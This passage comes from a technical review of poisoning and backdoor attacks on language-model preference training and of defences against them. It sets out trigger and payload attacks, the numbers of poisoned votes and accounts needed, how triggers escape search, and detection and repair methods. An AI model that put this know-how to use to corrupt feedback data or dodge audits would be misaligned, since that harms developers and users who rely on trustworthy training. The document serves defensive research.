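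In the second task, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following by 15 to 47. Truthfulness fell by only 2 to 20 points and honesty by less than 12. The attacker's examples were no weaker for honesty than for helpfulness, since the paired responses differed by 2.3 points for honesty and 1.9 for helpfulness on the dataset's own scale. Dishonesty may be harder to teach from a few thousand pairs, or the scoring model may be worse at recognising it.

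The training algorithm made less difference than the model. In a separate test on Llama-2 7B, the average damage to helpfulness and harmlessness was 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 points with IPO, a variant meant to reduce overfitting. Three other algorithms fell between them.

### Did larger models resist better?

The benchmark includes six model families at more than one size. The table lists each model's average score on the two tasks, in order of size. Higher scores mean a more successful attack.

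| Family | Parameters (billions) | Content injection | Alignment deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14 | 8, 29, 16, 31, 78 | 16, 23, 27, 28, 31 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4, 14 | 37, 82 | 24, 29 |
| OLMo | 1, 7 | 10, 15 | 13, 17 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13 | 67, 12 | 20, 24 |
| Gemma-2 | 2, 9 | 11, 9 | 20, 25 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9 | 2.3, 0.7 | 24, 27 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that size alone does not protect a model, and their results support this. On content injection, the largest model was the most vulnerable in three families and the least vulnerable in the other three. On alignment deterioration, the larger model did worse in every family. This may be partly because the score measures the drop from a clean model's level, so a larger model that starts with better answers can drop further.

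### How the effect grows with the rate

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% for three models. They report a log-linear relation between the rate r and the frequency f of the injected name:

ln f = a · r + b.

For Tesla in Microsoft's small model Phi-2, a is 93.94 and b is −7.22. The formula gives a frequency of 0.07% with no poison and 1.2% at a poisoning rate of 3%, close to the 1.3-point rise in the main experiment. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 2.6. For Qwen-1.5-14B, where a is 153.99, the factor is about 4.7.

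Under their formula, raising the rate from 0.01% to 0.1% increases the frequency by only 9% in Phi-2 and 15% in Qwen-1.5-14B, from below one answer in a thousand. Exponential growth of this kind is slow at low rates and steep at higher ones. This is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially.

The formula also fails at the upper end. For Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B, it gives 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, although the main experiment found a rise of 65 points. At 5%, it gives an impossible 140%. A curve that starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off near 100% would describe the data better. The poisoning rate at which an attack "works" would then depend on where the steep part lies, which differs between models and names.

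### A learned preference that seldom shows

A high rate doesn't guarantee a large effect either. The DPO test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* poisoned 10% of the pairs, more than three times the rate in PoisonBench's first task. Although both models learned the preference, they made the rewarded remarks about AI on only 30% and 7% of new prompts.

The same paper's main experiments used supervised fine-tuning instead, and those attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of test prompts at poisoning rates of 2% to 10%. The contrast exaggerates how much DPO protects, because the supervised tasks mostly required an answer option, a one-word label or a refusal, which is easier than working an unrequested opinion into a longer answer. The supervised tests also used different models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, and the researchers ran every configuration only once.

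PoisonBench is a closer comparison, since the DPO test adapted its training pipeline and both used Anthropic's data. With 3% of the data poisoned, the share of Qwen-2.5-7B's triggered answers that mentioned the injected names rose by 31 percentage points. Poisoning 10% achieved less in the later DPO test, possibly because the payload was different. PoisonBench's preferred response contained a name that the rejected one usually lacked, while the DPO test's two responses about AI gave similar information and differed in attitude.

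The poisoned Qwen model also gained 18.3 points on a helpfulness test, which could persuade a developer to keep the data. But that gain is measured against the model before any preference training, so it may come from the clean 90% of the pairs.

### Rate against count

The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from Souly and colleagues, who trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the larger models on proportionally more clean text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

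Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a more than 20-fold drop that did not weaken the attack. In a second experiment, the researchers continued pre-training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model at poisoning rates of 0.1% to 5%, with a trigger that switched its output to German. The attack's success again tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Their fine-tuning result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

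All of this was pre-training or supervised fine-tuning, and there are several reasons to doubt that 250 is a useful number for preference data.

A poisoned document provides far more training signal than a poisoned preference label, which records only which of two texts was preferred. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, and the model was trained to predict each of them, including several hundred tokens of gibberish per document.

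Clean documents also contain no information about an invented trigger, whereas honest preference pairs often bear on the behavior an attacker wants. If the attacker wants longer or more harmful answers, nearly every honest label on length or safety works against that goal. Using a separate reward model also adds the same sampling obstacle as in the "marzipan" case.

Preference experiments offer only weak evidence on whether the number of poisoned examples or their rate matters more. Hillel and colleagues found that unrelated votes barely weakened the effect of 100 poisoned ones, while Rando and Tramèr argued from their own results that the rate matters more. Baumgärtner and colleagues' Stanford dataset was eight times as large as their Anthropic one, yet less than twice as many poisoned pairs produced almost the same final win rate in the reward model. This suggests that the number matters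 more, but the clean reward model had already preferred most of the rewritten Stanford replies. A proper test would hold the number of poisoned pairs fixed, multiply the clean pairs by ten and then by a hundred, and train a reward model on each mixture.

Even the number of poisoned examples can be misleading if many are repeats or paraphrases of each other. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* compared two ways of making 200 poisoned supervised examples from 50 multiple-choice questions. The attack succeeded 56% of the time when each question was repeated four times, and more than 92% of the time when each was paraphrased four times. In a sentiment task, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time with 100 independently written examples, but less than 8% of the time with 200 examples derived from 50 originals, whether by repetition or paraphrasing. If preference training behaves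 the same way, a user who votes 200 times on one prompt has much less influence than one who votes on 200 different prompts.

### Repeated training and attacks without a trigger

Pathmanathan and colleagues found that 212 well-chosen flips can match randomly poisoning 4% of the data, but this result also depends on how long training lasts. After two passes over the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the triggered answers at 2.09, barely above the 1.99 for 212 random flips. The rating reached 3.42 only after five passes. By then the model had been trained on each of the 212 poisoned pairs five times, so the attack needed about 1,060 exposures in total.

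The results on the second measure are less favourable to the attacker. As measured by a clean reward model, the 212 selected flips caused damage of 2.46 after five passes, compared with 3.02 for random flips at 4%. The same number of random flips caused damage of only 0.08.

Without a trigger, the attack required flipping many more labels. On Mistral 7B, the attacker had to flip 25% of the labels, or more than 10,000, to make the model generally more harmful, even when using the clean model to choose them. Flipping 50% at random had about the same effect.

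If half of the labels are wrong at random, the dataset favours harmless and harmful responses equally, and the reward model learns to prefer neither. An attacker without a trigger therefore has to cancel the honest labels on the whole subject. With a trigger, the attacker supplies the only labels for a small set of prompts, so a few hundred labels can be enough. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider poisoning 25% of the data impractical and conclude that developers should protect the integrity of prompts.

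### What theory can guarantee

Theory might seem able to settle the matter by proving how many poisoned pairs any attack must use. Nika and colleagues prove such a minimum for DPO. Leaving out some rounding, the attacker has to add at least

3.6 · λ · (distance − tolerance)² − N pairs.

The distance is how far the target policy's parameters are from the reference model's, and the tolerance is how far the trained parameters may be from the target's. N is the number of clean pairs, and λ is the strength of a squared penalty that keeps the parameters near the reference model's.

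The proof assumes that the policy's log-probabilities are linear in fixed features and that training finds the exact optimum. Like Nika and colleagues' other results, it also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge and can choose pairs freely. A real contributor would therefore need at least as many pairs, provided that the simplified policy describes the model reasonably well.

Suppose λ is 1, the distance is 20 and the tolerance is negligible. With no clean data, the attacker needs at least 1,440 poisoned pairs. With 1,000 clean pairs, the minimum falls to 440, and with 1,440 it falls to zero. Clean data lowers the minimum because the proof must cover the case where the clean pairs already favour the attacker's goal. For a dataset as large as Anthropic's 42,500 comparisons, the bound is above zero only if the distance exceeds about 109. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound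 is uninformative when the clean dataset is large and the target is close.

Only the upper limits in the proofs, the numbers of poisoned pairs that always suffice, grow with the size of the clean dataset. An attacker may need far fewer pairs than these limits, so the proofs don't support Yang and colleagues' summary that the number needed is proportional to the size of the dataset. The proofs leave open whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned pairs or on their number.

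Yang and colleagues' minimum for label flips appears to conflict with Pathmanathan and colleagues' finding that a low β made their models more vulnerable. The minimum divides the pull of the honest data by 2β, which suggests that a low β protects the model by making each flip weaker. The two can be reconciled because β also scales the pull of the honest labels, so it largely cancels out of the fraction. Only the penalty on the parameters keeps its full strength as β falls.

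### From a rate to accounts and votes

If a service trains a reward model on a million votes, a poisoning rate of 1% means 10,000 dishonest votes. The number of accounts an attacker needs to cast them depends on how many votes the service accepts from each account and how many of the votes it collects go into training. The table also shows the case where a fixed count of 250 dishonest votes would be enough, a number borrowed from Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments only for illustration.

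| Assumption | Poisoned votes in training | Votes the attacker must cast | Accounts with 20 votes each | Accounts with 200 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% is needed and the service uses every vote | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1% is needed and the service uses one vote in 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 250 are needed and the service uses every vote | 250 | 250 | 13 | 2 |
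| 250 are needed and the service uses one vote in 100 | 250 | 25,000 | 1,250 | 125 |

The attacker needs between two and 50,000 accounts. If the developer trains on a random sample of the votes, the attacker needs a hundred times as many under either assumption, because they cannot tell which votes will be used. Paid annotation doesn't provide this protection if a few people label most of the comparisons. In a dataset of 42,500 comparisons, 1% is 425, and one of Anthropic's busiest early crowdworkers would have supplied about four times that many.

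An attacker with a narrow goal would also need far fewer than 1% of the votes. Suppose 2,000 of the million votes concern a little-known software package, and all of them are used in training. Another 500 dishonest votes would make up a fifth of the feedback on that package but only 0.05% of the dataset. The attacker could cast them from 25 accounts, with 20 votes per account.

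## Detecting and limiting poisoned feedback

### Limits on accounts

A cap on the votes from each account raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. If a developer applied OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer to labels, one account could supply at most 200 labels, or about 0.5% of a dataset of 42,500 comparisons. That is far below the 5% that clearly changed Rando and Tramèr's policies, but close to the 212 conversations that caused most of the damage to their reward model. With a cap of 20, an attacker would need 11 accounts to supply that many.

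The main drawback of a cap is that it requires more contributors. A cap of 200 means hiring at least 213 people, and a cap of 20 means hiring at least 2,125, whereas Anthropic got most of its early data from about 20. A cap also achieves little if one person can easily open many accounts. Phone or identity checks make that harder, but they turn away some honest users.

Caps also make coordinated accounts easier to spot. The 25 accounts that each cast 20 dishonest votes on a little-known software package stand out if they vote on nothing else. The package receives 0.2% of all votes on the service, so its share of their votes is 500 times the average. To match the average, each account would have to cast 10,000 votes in total, which a cap of 200 prevents. But the package's regular users may also vote on little else, so a filter for concentrated interest could exclude the people who know the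 subject best.

Developers can also screen contributors, rather than individual votes, by mixing in control questions that have a clear right answer. This catches vandals who answer falsely everywhere, but it misses a worker who lies only when a trigger or a chosen name appears, and whose overall agreement with colleagues therefore barely changes. For votes on chatbot responses, a developer could discard approval of any claim that the user had already typed into the prompt, as the attacker does in Hillel and colleagues' attack. This would also discard honest feedback on summaries and edited text.

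### Several judges for each pair

Majority voting gives a dataset limited protection because honest people often disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair is equally contested, that rate implies each contractor picks the more popular answer about 84% of the time. The table applies the 84% figure to a panel in which one member always votes for the less popular answer.

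| Judges per pair | Less popular answer wins, all judges honest | Less popular answer wins, one dishonest judge | Share of labels won by a view that 30% of people hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 100% | 30% |
| 3 | 7% | 30% | 22% |
| 5 | 3% | 13% | 16% |

Having several people judge each pair works well against an attacker who uses a secret trigger word. If two other people also judge each of the attacker's triggered pairs, the majority vote still matches the honest judgment on 70% of them, so the labels don't train the reward model to reverse its preferences when the word appears. The other two may also notice the odd word and report it.

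When an attack is spread over the whole dataset, such as one that favours long answers, the benefit of panels depends on vote caps. If dishonest accounts cast 5% of all votes, they add 4.2 percentage points of false labels with single judges. With panels of three, they add 3.8 points if they cast three times as many votes to keep their 5% share, but only 1.2 points if a cap holds them to their original number of votes.

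Three judges cost three times as much as one, and taking the majority's choice reduces the influence of sincere minorities as well as dishonest ones, as the last column shows. Keeping every vote instead preserves the 30%, but also counts each dishonest vote in full.

### Searching the data

Searching for strings that don't belong in normal text works badly one prompt at a time. ONION, an older filter, deletes each word of a prompt in turn and flags the prompt if the remaining text becomes much more predictable. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tested it on five different planted triggers. When set to flag 5% of clean prompts, it caught 7.8% of prompts containing Rando and Tramèr's trigger word and between 0% and 9.7% of those containing each of the other triggers. Random guessing would have caught 5%.

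Counting disagreements across the whole dataset is more promising. Suppose a developer has a clean reward model that agrees with about 73% of honest labels. Among 212 honestly labelled prompts that share a word, the model should disagree with about 57 labels. If the word is a trigger and the attacker has flipped all 212 labels, the model should disagree with about 155. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance, even when the developer checks tens of thousands of words.

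Counting disagreements works less well when the attacker picks the pairs carefully. RankPoison flips labels where a clean model has almost no preference, so disagreement rises much less. Baumgärtner and colleagues use fluent replies, and contrast their attack with an earlier one whose artificial triggers and wrong labels would be easy to find. A search for near-duplicates or repeated names might still catch these replies, but it would also flag stock answers and legitimate mentions of brands.

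A developer might go further and delete every label that differs from the clean model's prediction. In a dataset of 42,500 pairs with 5% flipped at random, this removes about 1,560 of the 2,125 false labels and lowers the poisoning rate to 1.9%. It also removes every honest label that differs from the clean model's prediction, about 10,800 in all, or more than a quarter of the honest labels. About 570 poisoned pairs remain, more than the 212 that were enough to corrupt a reward model. Similar filters had little effect in the label-flipping experiments.

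### Training that tolerates false labels

A robust loss builds the possibility of false labels into training. One common form assumes that a share ε of labels was flipped at random and replaces the predicted probability of a label, σ(m), with

(1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m).

With ε at 10%, a label that contradicts a reward margin of 3 produces a gradient of 0.26 against that margin instead of 0.95. This reduces the influence of isolated errors, but also of honest minority opinions that contradict a firm majority.

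A robust loss would hardly affect the marzipan attack. The 200 poisoned comparisons contradict nothing that the reward model has learned, and with the earlier penalty of L = 1 the word's score falls only from 3.91 to 3.82. The loss also weakens comparisons that contradict an established preference, even when the attacker established it, so an honest comparison that the word loses then pulls the score down with a force of 0.13 instead of 0.98.

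Random noise is the wrong model for an attack, because an attacker chooses labels to mislead. Yang, Lyu and colleagues from the University of California, Davis, make this criticism of five earlier robust methods in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (2025), since those methods assume only noisy labels. The paper offers a guarantee against deliberate attacks on a system that asks for feedback as it learns.

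The system compares each new behaviour m times with one fixed baseline and records the share of wins. It then looks up the reward that would produce this share under the Bradley–Terry formula. The attacker may flip up to C of the m results, and the developer must know C. The defence moves the share of wins part of the way towards 1:

adjusted share = share + [C / (C + m)] × (1 − share).

With 100 comparisons and a limit of 10 flips, the adjustment raises a 60% win share to 63.6%. It raises low shares the most, so the system keeps exploring behaviour that an attacker may have marked down. It does not recover the true share, which would be 70% if the attacker had turned ten wins into losses.

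The protection comes mainly from collecting many more comparisons than the attacker can corrupt. Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons the system will, with high probability, learn a policy close to the best one, whatever strategy the attacker follows within the limit on flips. The proof also assumes that the true reward is among the functions the system considers. They point out that no algorithm could withstand an attacker with no limit on flips.

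Their test used an 11-by-11 grid on which an agent should learn to move right while an attacker tries to make it move down. Their formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour queried and about 5 million flips, or fewer than one in a million. The defended agent chose the best move 97.72% of the time, the same as an undefended agent with no attacker. They did not report how an undefended agent performed under the same limited attack, and so few flips might not have misled one. A language model developer who collects three or five votes per pair has far too few for the proof to apply, but the proof's main requirement, a known limit on false votes per item, is a good reason to use caps and random assignment.

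### Scoring with and without a suspect string

Once a developer suspects a particular string, testing the reward model is cheap. For a possible trigger, the developer scores two responses to a prompt, adds the string to the prompt, and scores the same two responses again. These invented scores show what to look for:

| | Harmless response | Harmful response | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
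| With an ordinary extra word | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| With the suspect string | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 |

The suspect string lowers the margin between the two responses' scores by 2.7 points, while an ordinary word lowers it by 0.1. The margin matters more than either score because a shift that affects both scores equally cancels out.

To test whether a word is a payload, the developer adds it to a response instead of the prompt and compares the reward model's scores with and without it. If adding "marzipan" to an answer about tax returns raises the score by 3.9 points and adding "almond" raises it by 0.1, "marzipan" is suspect. The test should cover many prompts and several control words, since one odd result is weak evidence.

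The trigger's effect is easy to see in a strongly poisoned model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), from a semester project at ETH Zürich, describes tests on a reward model that Rando and Tramèr had trained with 10% poison. Adding the trigger reversed 92.5% of the Anthropic pairs that the model had ordered correctly without it. On questions designed to separate true answers from popular falsehoods, it reversed 96.9%.

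But clean reward models can also be unstable. In the same experiments, adding a warning to the better answer and praise to the worse one reversed 36% of the pairs that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public reward model, had ordered correctly. The figure was 76% for Beaver-7B, which its developers had trained for safety. The researchers tried up to five pairs of phrases on each example and kept the first that worked, so these rates are higher than a single pair would give. Still, a reversal alone doesn't prove poisoning, and an auditor needs to know how far harmless additions move the margin.

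### Why an unknown string is harder to find

An auditor who has no suspected trigger has to search for one. Llama-2's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens. Testing each one on 20 pairs takes 1.28 million scores, which is feasible for a developer. Testing every sequence of two tokens takes about 41 billion, and there are about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. The auditor could find a trigger step by step if part of it produced part of the effect, but attackers can prevent this. Shen, Cheng and colleagues tested one backdoor that was trained to respond only to four particular words in a set order. If the trigger is an emotion or a topic, there may be no single string to find.

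In 2024, Rando and colleagues organised a contest in which teams received five versions of Llama-2 7B, each with a different trigger. Teams had to find strings of 5 to 15 tokens that made the models' answers as harmful as possible. A clean reward model scored the answers, and the organisers added up the five average scores. Lower totals meant more harmful answers.

| Strings added to the questions | Total score |
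|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Third-placed team's | −20.4 |
| Second-placed team's | −29.7 |
| Winning team's | −33.4 |
| The planted triggers | −37.7 |

The team that placed second among 12 valid entries recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. The top two teams looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between the five models. For four of the models, this cut the winners' list of candidate tokens from 32,000 to between 33 and 62. Fifty candidates in five positions give about 300 million possible sequences, few enough for a guided random search.

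The teams had help that a real auditor would lack. They knew that every model had a trigger, and the organisers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. They could also compare each model with four siblings, which the organisers consider unlikely in practice. The siblings helped to separate the effect of a trigger from that of the training the models shared. A developer can compare a model with its reference model, but ordinary training also changes a model's representations, so a difference between the two need not come from a trigger.

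A search can also find a string that works but isn't the planted trigger. For one model, the winners' string produced more harmful answers than the real trigger and shared no tokens with it. A developer who blocked only that string would leave the backdoor in place. The contest's models were finished policies with a 25% poisoning rate, so the results provide little evidence about weaker backdoors in reward models.

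### Looking inside the reward model

No team in the contest relied solely on studying the models' internal workings. The ETH Zürich researchers took this approach with reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features (16,384 in their case), most of them inactive for any given text. They trained a small classifier on the differences between two responses' features to tell ordinary pairs from pairs whose order the trigger had reversed.

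On Anthropic's data, the classifier was right 92.7% of the time. The same kind of classifier without the autoencoder was right only 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. This may explain why filters that look for unusual internal representations have done so poorly.

The researchers then repaired the scores without retraining the reward model. They suppressed the 200 features that the trigger raised most. This restored the right order in 95.1% of the reversed pairs, compared with 14.1% when they suppressed 200 random features. It also put 4.4% of the ordinary pairs that the model had previously ordered correctly in the wrong order. A second method, which learned a correction to each score, misordered fewer ordinary pairs but repaired only 21.3% of the reversed ones.

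The main weakness is that the developer must already know the trigger, or at least be able to reproduce its effect, to train the classifier and choose the features. Someone who already knows the string can find it in a prompt with an ordinary text search. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* did test its detector on unfamiliar phrases and paraphrases, where accuracy fell from about 94% to 83% and 73%, but those tests used an unpoisoned model. It reports no test of whether a detector trained on one trigger can find another.

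Suppression can also damage a good reward model. When the researchers suppressed features linked to paraphrasing in Skywork's Qwen3-4B model, its score on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, fell from 83.0% to 59.6%. The poisoned model lost only half a point, from an already low score of 41.8%. A developer would want strong evidence of poisoning before accepting a loss as large as the Skywork model's.

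### Asking a model to name its trigger

Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained poisoned language models to propose what their own triggers might be. They planted five backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Asking the models about their triggers failed, and so did fine-tuning them to infer questions from answers, although that fine-tuning turned out to be a necessary first step.

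The second step was reinforcement learning. The poisoned model proposed a trigger, the researchers attached it to ten prompts, and the model received a reward based on how often the trigger caused the bad behaviour, with a bonus for short triggers. Good guesses were rare at first, so the researchers stored them and reused them in later rounds. In four of the five cases the reward then jumped. The overlap between the proposed and the real trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from at most 0.008 to between 0.54 and 1.

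The method avoids an exhaustive search, but the developer has to know what the backdoor does. A developer looking for harmful compliance can recognise and reward a successful guess, but can't do so for behaviour they don't suspect, such as promoting a brand. The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and that the training requires far more computation than traditional defences. The first step also reuses the poisoned training data, so the method does not suit a developer who has only the finished model.

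The idea would need changes to work on reward models, because they output a number rather than text. A separate language model could propose strings and be rewarded for how much each one changes the margin. Its early successes would also be rare, and it would have no memory of the poisoned data to guide its guesses.

### Separate data for the reward model and the policy

A developer who cannot find the poisoned data can still avoid using it to train both the reward model and the policy. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest using a separate data source for each, because in their re-ranking test a clean reward model seldom chose replies with the promoted name until most replies contained it. They did not train the policy further on the clean model's choices.

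If a clean reward model scores replies the same with or without a name, and a tenth of the policy's replies contain it, about a tenth of the winning replies will contain it too. Training with the clean model therefore stops making the name more common but doesn't make it rarer. This explains the limit in their result, where separation comes too late once nine replies in ten contain the name.

Separation should work better against harmful answers, which a clean reward model penalizes. Sanderson and colleagues' full training runs support this, since their backdoor lasted only when both stages were poisoned. Fluent praise for a company is harder to stop. The clean reward model in *Best-of-Venom* already preferred most of the Stanford rewrites that mentioned a name, so it might have encouraged them.

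The prompts used for reinforcement learning also need to be separate from contributors' prompts. An attacker's prompts give the policy extra chances to try the rewarded behaviour. Using fresh prompts would remove those chances, but it might also make the policy less capable on the topics contributors care about.

This defense requires a second dataset, and many developers reuse public collections because preference data is expensive. The two datasets may also not be independent, since an attacker could contribute to both. Choosing a smaller reward model is no substitute. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried one with 770 million parameters instead of 3 billion, and it was also vulnerable.

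### Checking and repairing the finished model

After training, a developer can compare the new policy with the previous one by scoring both models' answers with a clean reward model. The average score over all prompts is a poor test for a trigger, because a trigger that appears in one prompt in 10,000 and lowers the answer's score by 5 points lowers the average by only 0.0005. The developer can instead sort the prompts by how much their scores dropped, which puts the affected ones at the top if the test set contains any.

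Another useful check is to find the prompts on which the clean and suspect reward models disagree most about the new answers. Neither comparison reveals a payload that the clean model also scores highly, and an average score can rise after an attack, as it did under RankPoison. Building a clean model requires labels from a trusted group, and if that group is small, some of the disagreements will reflect honest differences in taste between it and the public.

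If the new policy is bad, the developer can restore the old one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. However, users then lose the update's real improvements, and the poisoned votes stay in the dataset, where they could affect the next training run. To remove them, the developer needs a record of which account supplied each label and which models learned from it, but storing that record reduces contributors' privacy.

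Deleting an attacker's accounts and retraining is the cleanest repair, but it is expensive and may be incomplete. If the developer knows the trigger or payload, adding new honest examples will probably cost less, since ten of them worked as well against "marzipan" as deleting 155 poisoned comparisons.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues obtained a similar result in supervised training. They took the five best triggers each model proposed, attached them to prompts paired with safe answers, and retrained on about 1,000 such examples while leaving the original poison in the data. Harmful compliance on prompts containing Rando and Tramèr's trigger word fell from 79% to 5%. Accurate guesses were essential, since strings from a standard gradient-based search lowered the figure only to 74%.

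This repair also lowered scores on XSTest, which checks among other things whether a model refuses harmless requests, by 4 to 16 points for three of the four backdoors tested. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. A model that has learned to refuse whenever a suspicious phrase appears may also refuse some people who use that phrase innocently.
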